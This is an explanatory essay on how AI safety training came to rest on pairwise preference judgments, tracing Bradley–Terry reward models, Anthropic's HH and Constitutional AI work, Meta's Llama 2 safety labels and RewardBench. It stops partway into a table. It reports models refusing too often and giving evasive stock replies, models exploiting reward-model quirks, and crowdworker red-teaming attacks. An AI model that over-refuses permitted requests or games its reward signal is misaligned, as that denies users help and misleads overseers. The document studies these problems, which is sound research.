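# Harmlessness as a Choice Between Two Replies: How AI Safety Training Came to Rest on Pairwise Preferences, and What They Leave Out

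## What is a pairwise preference judgment, and why use one?

A pairwise preference judgment, or pairwise comparison, is a decision about which of two replies to the same prompt is better. The judge can be a paid worker, an ordinary user, an expert or another language model. Developers of AI chatbots use large numbers of these judgments to shape how a language model answers. Since 2021 they have often used them to teach models to avoid harm, and may then ask the judge which reply is more harmful instead of which is better. The usual alternative is an absolute judgment, a label or score for one reply on its own, such as "unsafe" or 2 out of 5.

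### How a choice becomes a training signal

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different replies. To collect a comparison, the developer generates two replies to a prompt and shows them to a judge side by side. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasp nest under the roof. One reply recommends a pest controller and explains how to keep clear of the nest in the meantime, while the other recommends burning the nest with petrol. The judge picks the first reply, and the developer records the prompt, both replies and the judge's choice.

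*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical set-up at the AI company Anthropic. Workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and chose the more helpful one. For the harmlessness half of what became the HH dataset, they chose the more harmful one instead. They could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

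Asking a person about every reply during training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what the person would have chosen. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

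P(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^(score B − score A))

If reply A scores 3 and reply B scores 1, the gap is 2, and the formula gives the probability that a judge chooses A as 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual choice. With a gap of 2, the penalty is about 0.13 if the judge chose A and about 2.13 if the judge chose B, so confident mistakes move the scores most. The formula uses only the gap, so scores of −7 and −9 would also give 88%, and the scale has no natural zero.

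Bai and colleagues tested whether real choices follow this curve. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons tracked it very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident, meaning that the higher-scored reply won somewhat more often than the gap in scores implied.

The last stage is reinforcement learning, which together with the earlier steps makes up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left alone, this process tends to find replies that score well for bad reasons. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

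reward = score − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The number β sets the size of the penalty for drift. At β = 0.1, a reply that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.23 points. The penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto a single type of answer. It also keeps replies similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful.

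Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and optimised a language model against one of the two. The two reward models agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the one held back, a sign that the language model was exploiting quirks of that reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization in 2023. It trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. Its loss, written out in *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), keeps the Bradley–Terry form, which depends on the gap between the two replies.

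### From psychology to chatbots

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces pairwise comparison to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgment. In Thurstone's model, each item has a hidden quality, and a person comparing two items perceives the difference with random error that follows a bell curve. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 model uses a logistic curve instead, which makes the scores easier to compute. Both models estimate all the hidden scores jointly from the whole set of comparisons, so a sparse selection of pairs is enough to recover a common scale. This avoids having to compare every pair, the number of which grows with the square of the number of items. Examiners have since used the approach to grade students' work.

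*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought pairwise comparisons to modern reinforcement learning, using simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. These picks trained a reward model, which was then used to train the robot or game player. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers likened the predicted rewards to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. Under the plain formula, the chance of error approaches zero as the gap grows, but real people sometimes slip even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random.

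Three years later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI ran the full procedure on text. Workers compared about 64,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Judges preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

### The case for comparing

People use rating scales differently. Raj examined PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and found that some annotators compress the scale, some stretch it and some start from a different baseline. Fitting a separate scale to each of 1,394 people, with a correction for small samples, reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.6% compared with using one scale for everyone. On a separate set of harm ratings, the error fell by 9.7%. Strict and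 lenient graders can still agree about which of two replies is worse, which is all they have to decide in a pairwise comparison.

Ratings from the same person also vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator in PRISM gave scores of 87 and 54 at different times to the same reply, a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

Comparing is usually quicker and more accurate as well. The most direct evidence comes from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), which reports seven tasks on the crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk, each with 100 people. Each person either gave numbers or picked the larger of two items, and the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could compare the two methods. Comparing produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances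 between cities, the error rate was 17% for direct comparisons and 46% for converted estimates, and the median times were 84 and 305 seconds. For rating advertising taglines, which is closer to judging chatbot replies, the error rates were only slightly different, at 29% and 31%. Taglines have no right answer, so error in that task was measured as disagreement between people.

A comparison yields one bit of information, while a score out of 100 can take many values. Shah and colleagues therefore say that comparing works better than scoring only when its errors are low enough to make up for how little each answer contains, a condition that later advocates of comparisons tend to omit. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on the robotics tasks, but neither was consistently ahead on the Atari games.

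The remaining argument is that people can recognise good behaviour even when nobody can write down the goal. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognise the desired behaviour without being able to demonstrate it, and hardly anyone can specify a backflip as a formula over joint angles. Bai and colleagues applied the same idea to conversation and largely left "helpful" and "harmful" to the workers' own intuitions. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on current practice, Lambert says that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. This is a good argument for using human judgment but a weaker one for using pairs, because someone who can recognise a good answer can also score it out of 7.

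### When people do both

Rating replies one at a time and comparing them in pairs often lead to different preferences, though the two methods should mostly agree if they measured the same thing with different amounts of noise. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. One group of crowdworkers scored individual replies from 1 to 7, and another group saw the same replies in pairs and chose one or declared them equal. GPT-3.5-Turbo also did both tasks. The researchers then turned every pair of ratings into an implied choice and checked it against the direct comparison. The two disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs that humans judged and 58% of those that GPT-3.5-Turbo judged.

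| Outcome for a pair of replies | Humans (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and comparison agree | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Ratings tie, comparison picks a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings pick a winner, comparison says equal | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Ratings and comparison pick opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements, then, are cases where one method produced a tie and the other a winner. When both methods produced a winner for the human pairs, they agreed about two times in three. Different people did the two tasks, so some of the gap is ordinary disagreement between people. Even within the comparison task, a fourth worker matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when one side said "equal". Disagreement between people does not explain the gap for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did both tasks.

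Bansal and colleagues attribute the mismatch to annotators weighing different qualities under the two formats. One of their own checks suggests that noise also plays a large part. They collected another set of ratings with both replies in view, and the two sets of ratings implied different choices 58% of the time, at least as often as ratings disagreed with comparisons.

The format used for evaluation also affected which trained system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on each kind of feedback and used each model to pick the best of 64 replies. When humans compared the chosen replies with those of a reference model, the system trained on comparisons won 45.1% of the time and the one trained on ratings won 39.2%, against a baseline of 33.9%. When humans rated the replies instead, the system trained on ratings was ahead by less than a percentage point.

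A later study found much closer agreement between scores and choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators working for the chipmaker NVIDIA scored both replies for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then chose between them. The strength of their preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in scores. Some of that closeness comes from the design, since people who have just scored two replies 4 and 2 are likely to choose the first, and the researchers averaged the three most similar annotations for each pair. Even so, the annotators consistently favoured one reply in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores, a difference too small to show on the five-point scale.

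Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two replies higher. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0%, the one trained on plain comparisons 91.5%, and the one trained on comparisons weighted by strength of preference 92.7%. The best model, at 93.7%, was trained first on ratings and then on weighted comparisons. With careful annotators, the format made little difference.

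Comparisons can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their choices after three days with their earlier answers hidden, and favoured the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but it suggests that giving every comparison equal weight means counting many choices that people would not repeat.

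AI judges now supply much of this feedback, and the evidence for having them compare replies directly is mixed. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that two AI judges agreed 88% of the time on which of two pieces of advice was better when they compared them directly, and 75% of the time when they scored them separately. But agreement between models can come from a shared bias. Placing two replies side by side also makes small differences visible, including ones that should not count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote the losing reply of a pair to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, without improving it. The judge's verdict flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases with separate scores.

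The cleanest test of the two formats is *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which the same experts both rated and compared 150 Chinese paintings. This design removes the main weakness of the study by Bansal and colleagues. Agreement among the experts, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and comparisons kept their advantage when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. But the comparisons alone only placed the paintings in order on a scale with arbitrary units. To say that a painting deserved a 4, the researchers had to fix the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Chatbot developers seldom take that step. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairs reduced to "chosen" and "rejected", and keeps any ratings separate.

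## How did harmlessness become a choice between two replies?

In early 2022, comparing replies was only one way to teach a chatbot to avoid harm. That January, *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described how Google had instead judged each reply on its own. The team first wrote a list of rules that its chatbot should never break, covering risks of harm, unjust treatment of people, and misinformation. Some rules concern obvious dangers, such as instructions for violent assault. Others exclude tax advice, claims about medicines, and support for or opposition to a political candidate.

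Crowdworkers then held about 8,000 conversations with the model. Some chatted naturally, some raised sensitive topics, and some tried to provoke the model into breaking the rules. For each of the roughly 48,000 replies, three other workers answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" to whether it broke the rules. A reply scored 1 if at least two of the three said "no" for every objective on the list, and 0 otherwise, so a "maybe" counted against it. The workers judged about 86% of the replies safe. If two replies to the wasp-nest question recommended petrol, both would score 0, but one would still win a comparison.

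Google's researchers trained the chatbot to predict these scores for its own drafts. For each user message, the model wrote several drafts and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by quality, giving three times as much weight to making sense as to being specific or to being interesting. Each draft had to pass the safety check on its own, however good it was otherwise.

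Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that Google's labels separated acceptable replies from unacceptable ones but did not record severity, meaning how bad a harm would be if it happened. A racial slur and a stock tip both scored 0, although the slur is much worse. The researchers suggested that a whole-number scale might capture such differences. They also noted that merging all their rules into a single score made it hard to give one rule more weight than another, and that they had written the rules for American society, while norms differ elsewhere.

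### Ranking tasks and pass-or-fail tasks

Anthropic had already begun a different approach. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues set out to build an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless", and briefly explained each word. They wrote that a harmless assistant should not insult or discriminate, even by implication. It should politely refuse to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, ideally recognise disguised requests for such help, and take care when its advice could have serious consequences. They added that people and cultures differ on what is harmful and how harmful it is, and that the judgement also depends on what the user asks, who the user is, and when and where the assistant is used.

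The notes could have become a list of rules like Google's. Instead, the researchers wrote pairs of replies, one better and one worse, with about fifty pairs each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and another fifty or so for other qualities. To test a language model on a pair, they calculated how much more probable each reply became once the model had seen the question:

value of a reply = log(P(reply given the question) / P(reply))

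Dividing by the reply's overall probability makes it easier to compare replies of very different lengths. The model passed if the better reply had the higher value. It could therefore get a perfect score on harmlessness even if the better reply in every pair was unacceptable. The researchers wrote the pairs themselves, so they could make sure the better reply was a good one. Later datasets lacked that safeguard because their replies came from models.

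The chat interface followed the same pattern, by default showing two replies and letting the user choose one, usually the more helpful and honest. The researchers used it to compare models and collect feedback, and noted that a very similar interface would work for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output to find its faults. The format for judging harm thus came from a tool used mainly to judge helpfulness.

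Askell and colleagues also asked when learning from preferences is worth the extra effort over imitation, a simpler method in which a model trains only on good examples. They compared the two methods on nine tasks, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. For the preference method, they trained on pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry penalty.

In three of the tasks, a model had to rank options by picking the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of a description, or the more pleasant of two scenarios. Preference training did far better than imitation on all three, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On the other six tasks, which had right and wrong answers, the two methods performed about equally well. These tasks included writing code that passes its tests and deciding whether an action is morally acceptable.

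The researchers found this fairly intuitive. When the quality of examples varies by degree, training by imitation means either keeping only the few best or imitating mediocre ones too, while preference training can use the whole range. The researchers also cautioned that the result came from a small number of datasets, and that imitation had an advantage on the coding task because their models had already been trained on a lot of similar code. Another team, working on mathematics problems with far less data, had found a clearer advantage from using a model to check answers.

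Harm avoidance has features of both kinds of task. Rudeness and careless medical advice come in degrees, but whether to give someone working instructions for a bomb is much closer to pass or fail. Askell and colleagues' own examples of pass-or-fail tasks include whether code passes its tests and whether an action is morally acceptable. Given their results, the large gains from preference training should not be taken for granted in the part of harm avoidance where the stakes are highest. The experiment does not show that comparisons are bad at teaching harmlessness, because it compared preference training with imitation and not with absolute labels. But the researchers acknowledged that their penalty was not the natural choice for questions of correctness, and that predicting whether each example is correct would be better. They used the penalty anyway to keep the same design for all the tasks.

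They also had to adapt the moral questions to the format. A statement that people had labelled acceptable appeared twice in its training pair, once followed by the right label and once by the wrong one. The model therefore still learned whether each statement was acceptable. A pair of different replies to a user records only which reply was preferred, not whether either was acceptable.

In another experiment, the researchers gave their models practice on millions of pairs from public websites, such as a popular and a less popular answer to the same question, before training them on scarce human judgments. They tried giving only the order of each pair, and also attaching the words "good" and "bad" to the texts, so that the model had to match each text with its label. Labelled practice worked better. On average it added about 5 percentage points of accuracy when the models went on to learn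 from 500 pairs, and about 2 points with 5,000. A plausible reason is that models have to unlearn a detailed ranking when they move to a new setting, while a rough sense of good and bad carries over. A small test with artificial data supported this explanation.

### Asking for the worse reply

The HH dataset made comparisons the standard way to train for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues noted that Google's work used absolute ratings rather than comparisons, but they did not test which worked better for harmlessness.

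In the red-teaming half of the project, a worker opened a page headed with an instruction to make an AI assistant say bad things. The worker might ask for help planning a bank robbery or try to get the model to use abusive language. The worker picked the more harmful of the two replies, then tried again, continuing the conversation from that reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In the helpfulness half, workers asked for ordinary help and continued from the better reply, so those conversations tended to improve as they went on, while the red-teaming ones got worse.

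Choosing the worse reply let workers push a model as far as possible toward harmful behaviour, which suited Anthropic's other research on such behaviour. It also avoided a conflict in early versions of the task, when workers sometimes had to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply, which confused them and led to errors. But Bai and colleagues came to regret the design. Each conversation continued from the worse reply, so the data contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The models learned what to avoid but very little about what to do instead, which contributed to their refusing too often. The researchers recommended that others let workers choose the better reply, and planned to do so themselves.

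Bai and colleagues left the meaning of "harmful" to the workers because they wanted to test their training methods, not to prescribe how an assistant should behave. They also hoped that a large and varied collection of judgments would be as valuable as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one. They did not think researchers alone should decide how deployed AI behaves, and suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might one day collect the comparisons.

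Leaving the word open made it very broad. Partway through the project, the researchers sent their regular workers suggestions for new attacks, such as asking the model for tips on getting away with a bank robbery, having it continue a list of swear words, and asking why it is important to add machine screws when cooking pasta. The last tested whether the model would correct a false assumption, and they advised workers to treat factual mistakes, or at least confident ones, as harmful. A reply that accepted the assumption about screws could lose a comparison, as could one that helped with the robbery, and the two losses would count the same.

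The red-teaming comparisons also came almost entirely from one early stage of the project:

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| An early model trained to behave as if it had read sample conversations with a good assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The replies that an early reward model scored highest, usually out of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

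The researchers collected 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. As the models improved, they kept collecting helpfulness comparisons on the newer models' replies, but about 95% of the harmlessness comparisons were of replies from the early model. The reward model therefore had little training data for scoring the later models' replies for harm.

### What equal weighting discards

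Once Bai and colleagues had dropped the weakest preferences, they treated strong and mild ones alike and allowed no ties. Strength of preference would have been an imperfect guide to severity in any case, because it describes the gap between two replies. A worker might strongly prefer a polite answer to a mild insult, although little is at stake, but have hardly any preference between two similar sets of bomb-making instructions, although both are dangerous. The first pair would then enter the dataset and the second would be dropped. The detailed guidance for the helpfulness task likewise asked workers to choose a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or bad, and especially if both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. This was sensible advice for workers who could only choose between A and B, whereas Google's system would have let them mark both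 replies as unsafe.

When both replies were harmful but the worker clearly preferred one, the pair stayed in the dataset. The reward model then learned to score the less harmful reply higher, with no record that that reply was harmful too.

The workers' choices were noisy. Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 of the pairs and agreed with the workers roughly 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with similar projects. The sample mixed helpfulness and red-teaming data, so the figure does not measure agreement about harm alone, and the researchers suspected that its pairs were harder than average. They had chosen their regular workers for the quality of their writing, not for agreement with others, because they thought people who held more interesting conversations would also be better judges. Agreement was also difficult to check, because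 workers who raised harder topics agreed less with reviewers.

### Two qualities in one score

Helpfulness and harmlessness had separate datasets, but the final reward model had to score both with a single number. To see how much the two goals conflicted, Bai and colleagues trained reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of red-teaming data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then tested each model on both kinds of comparison.

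A reward model trained only on ordinary requests did much worse than chance on red-teaming prompts, and one trained only on red-teaming did much worse than chance on ordinary requests. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so what these models had learned led them to prefer the wrong reply. This is probably because the reply that does what the user wants on a red-teaming prompt is often the more harmful one. A model trained only on ordinary requests gives that reply the higher score, while one trained only on red-teaming gives high scores to refusals, even of reasonable requests.

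Mixing the data largely solved this problem for the biggest models. Their average accuracy on the two tests rose steeply once the training data included some of each kind, and then changed little across a wide range of mixtures. Small models were more sensitive to the proportions. The researchers saw the same pattern when they kept all the data and changed the weight on harmlessness instead:

total penalty = helpfulness penalty + λ × harmlessness penalty

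Raising the harmlessness weight λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. A weight of 2 or 3 gave a better average than a weight of 1, which makes sense given that there was less harmlessness data. The weight applies to harmlessness as a whole, so within the red-teaming data, a comparison about swearing still counts as much as one about violence.

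The researchers suggest that a large reward model in effect first classifies the request as ordinary or red-teaming and then scores the reply accordingly. Another of their experiments makes this plausible, since the two kinds of request were fairly easy to tell apart. They measured how far a request's internal representation in the language model lay from those of ordinary requests for help. Given one random request of each kind, this measure identified the red-teaming one about 85% of the time without using any examples of red-teaming. With ten examples, the figure rose to 94%. Requests that look harmful but are not, or the reverse, would be a harder test.

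Models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness were much harder to provoke into harmful replies than models trained only for helpfulness, and they were still very helpful. The reward models' scores also partly matched absolute judgments of harm. When the researchers ran the reward models on an older set of chatbot conversations in which people had labelled each reply as harmful or not, the harmful replies scored significantly lower on average, so the comparisons had taught the models something about harm that carried over to other data. But a lower average does not establish the score at which a reply becomes unacceptable, and Bai and colleagues say that they focused on average behaviour and left the worst cases for later.

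### How well did people agree about harm?

In a companion study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) analysed 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on models of several sizes, with and without safety training. They say they showed two replies at each turn because this doubled a worker's chances of catching the model misbehaving and produced the pairs needed to train a reward model. Two was also the simplest number to display. They left "harmful" undefined because they considered it "a complex and subjective concept".

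The study did collect absolute judgments, but of whole attacks rather than single replies. After each conversation, the attacker rated the attack's success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Most ratings fell near either end of the scale, and attackers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. The researchers also tried asking how harmful the model's replies were and how easily someone could act on them, but did not report the answers because they showed no clear pattern. This is a point in favour of comparisons, or at least suggests that a workable scale for harm takes more than adding a question to the form.

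For a second measure, the researchers ran the reward model on every reply and took the lowest score in each conversation. This score tended to be lower when the attacker reported success, but the two measures did not always agree. By the reward model's scores, RLHF models became steadily harder to attack as they got larger, while the attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The trend in the scores may be real, but the researchers had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from that same reward model.

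To see whether other people would agree with the attackers, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance:

| Who was compared, and how | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Attacker and three reviewers, scale from 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Attacker and three reviewers, success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
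| Three reviewers only, success or failure | 0.55 |

The researchers described this as poor to fair agreement. People agreed more on whether an attack had succeeded than on how well it had succeeded, which is a problem for measuring severity with a simple scale.

The comparisons in the HH dataset were not obviously more reliable than absolute judgments of harm. If chance agreement is 50%, the 63% agreement between researchers and workers corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, since (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26. The agreement figures for the two kinds of judgment come from different tasks. A whole conversation gives a judge more to go on than a single pair of replies, and the 63% includes judgments of helpfulness. Still, the figures are no evidence that Anthropic's workers agreed about harm more readily when they compared replies.

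About 50 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, and some saved time by reusing a template, such as asking for an insulting term for some group that begins with a given letter. When reviewers sorted the 1,000 conversations by topic, the most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behaviour and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the rarer topics. Since the reward model gave each comparison equal weight, it learned most about the harms that workers tried most often, whether or not those were the most serious.

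Judging a reply about making a bomb or methamphetamine also takes some knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their workers had it. A worker without that knowledge might judge the more alarming of two replies to be more harmful, even when the calmer one contained working instructions. The researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations or letting workers flag attacks that needed an expert to judge.

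The team decided to publish the attacks even though others could use the data to train a more harmful model. They concluded that the benefit to safety research probably outweighed that risk.

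## How did the comparison spread to AI judges, other developers and benchmarks?

Anthropic's workers judged harm inconsistently, and their choices had helped teach its models to meet sensitive questions with stock phrases such as "I can't answer that". In December 2022 the company published *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model using a short list of written principles, which they called a constitution, instead of human labels for harm. They wanted to save human effort and get rid of evasive replies. They also wanted training goals that people could read, since nobody can look through tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise what a model would learn from them.

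### A new judge for the same question

The first stage of the method uses no comparisons. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it a red-teaming prompt, such as a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model typically complied. They then asked it to identify the harmful content in its reply and rewrite the reply without it. In the wifi example, the rewrite called hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The team ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. They then trained a fresh language model to imitate the rewritten replies, along with ordinary helpful ones.

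The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and with large models, skipping them and asking directly for a rewrite worked almost as well.

The second stage used comparisons again. The model from the first stage generated two replies to each red-teaming prompt. A second language model, the feedback model, received the conversation, the two replies labelled A and B, and a randomly chosen principle for deciding between them. Under one principle, which begins "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?", the feedback model had to choose the reply that a wise and friendly person would be more likely to give.

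A worker simply picks A or B, but a language model gives each answer a probability, and the researchers used these probabilities as soft labels:

target for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

Suppose the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.56 and "B" a probability of 0.24, with the rest spread over other words. The target for A is then 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.7. The reward model matches this target when it scores A about 0.85 points above B, a gap that the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a 70% probability. If the label were simply "A", the target would be 1, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart. Probability targets, called soft labels, worked much better than plain choices, probably because the feedback model's probabilities were a fairly good guide to how often it was right.

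The researchers also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it answered. On a test set of 438 pairs, this made large models noticeably better at finding the preferable reply. But the written reasoning usually ended by committing to one answer, which pushed the model's probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and chatbots trained on such labels gave more extreme replies. They got the best results by limiting the probabilities used for training to between 40% and 60%. Under that limit, the target gap between two replies' scores is never more than about 0.41 points, whether the worse reply is a mild insult or a working recipe for a poison.

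From there the procedure was ordinary RLHF. The team trained a reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic had replaced the human judges of harm with a model but still asked which reply was less harmful. The principles gave the feedback model more guidance than the HH workers had received, but it could not answer that both replies were unacceptable.

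### Less harmful, or less evasive?

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models with each other, and the researchers converted about 18,000 of these choices into Elo ratings. Models trained on AI comparisons were rated significantly more harmless than those trained on human ones, with little loss of helpfulness. Having the feedback model write out its reasoning made the chatbot slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

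Part of this lead probably came from new instructions. The researchers told the crowdworkers that when two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over one that was evasive. The team had trained the rival models on older human comparisons, in which workers judged harm alone and probably rewarded evasion. The new models were almost never evasive, so the new instructions favoured them.

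The harmlessness rating of the models trained on human comparisons fell late in training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues also measured harm on an absolute scale, using a model trained to predict the 0-to-4 ratings of attack success that Anthropic had collected in its red-teaming study. They applied it to 256 replies to each of 64 prompts and found that the same models became less harmful as training went on. The researchers suspect that the models were losing comparisons because they were growing more evasive, which a rating built from comparisons cannot distinguish from growing more harmful.

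Models trained too much on AI feedback became overly harsh toward people who made harmful requests, or added boilerplate reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers had also written the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a wider group of people should redo them.

### Meta adds grades and labels

Other developers kept human judges but gave them more to do. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its chat models. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between replies from two versions of the model. Meta's researchers picked this format mainly because it let them gather a wide variety of prompts, and they thought other formats were worth exploring. They did not test whether comparing two replies was the best way to judge harm.

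Meta did avoid some of the problems with the HH dataset. Its annotators judged safety and helpfulness under separate guidelines, and it trained a separate reward model for each. It also collected new comparisons every week on its latest models, whereas nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons came from one early model. Even so, Meta added Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons to the training data for its safety reward model, so the choices of Anthropic's workers helped shape Meta's chatbot too.

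Annotators also marked the preferred reply as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta turned these four grades into a margin in the reward model's penalty:

penalty = log(1 + e^(margin − (score of preferred reply − score of other reply)))

Meta tried two versions, and the stronger one used margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the penalty is about 0.13 for a "negligibly better" pair but 1.31 for a "significantly better" one, so training pushes the second pair's scores further apart. In a test on helpfulness data, this margin raised accuracy slightly, from 79.1% to 80.7% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 62.9% overall. It also drove scores toward the extremes, which the researchers thought might disturb reinforcement learning.

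The most revealing addition was a safety label, which recorded whether each reply in a pair was safe:

| Replies in the pair | Share of safety data | Accuracy of safety reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

In more than a third of the pairs, annotators had to choose between two unsafe replies. Only 18% of pairs contained one safe and one unsafe reply. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, because its researchers believed that people would also find the safer reply better. The reward model was very good at telling safe replies from unsafe ones, but only a little better than guessing at everything else.

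The accuracy figures in the table are for a reward model that had also trained directly on the safety labels. Its overall accuracy at picking the preferred reply was 64.5%, barely higher than the 63.7% for a version trained on the choices alone. But the share of unsafe replies scored below 0.5, the midpoint of the scale, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on pairs therefore barely reflected a large improvement in spotting unsafe replies.

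Meta also needed a cut-off for reinforcement learning. Its system used a reply's safety score as the reward if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the reply's helpfulness score. On Meta's test data, 89% of the replies below the cut-off were unsafe, but 45% of all unsafe replies scored above it. If one of those replies answered an untagged prompt, the system rewarded it for helpfulness alone.

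Some evidence also supports using these scores on single replies. When Meta had three people rate replies on a seven-point scale, the reward models' average scores rose with the ratings. Anthropic found something similar for its own reward models, but both results concern averages and do not establish a cut-off.

### A benchmark made of pairs

By early 2024 developers had published dozens of reward models, but they usually tested them on held-out parts of old training sets such as HH. Annotators disagreed so often in those datasets that accuracy rarely exceeded 60% to 70%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) offered a cleaner test, using pairs in which people had verified that one reply was better. A reward model gets a pair right by scoring that reply higher, and guessing succeeds half the time.

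The safety section has 740 pairs. In 490 of them the right choice is to refuse, for example when the request is dangerous or offensive. The other 250 use harmless questions that contain alarming words, and the right choice is to answer. The two groups together expose reward models that have simply learned to like refusals, or to dislike them:

| Reward model | Correct on dangerous requests | Correct on harmless questions with alarming words | Safety score |
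|---|---|---|---|
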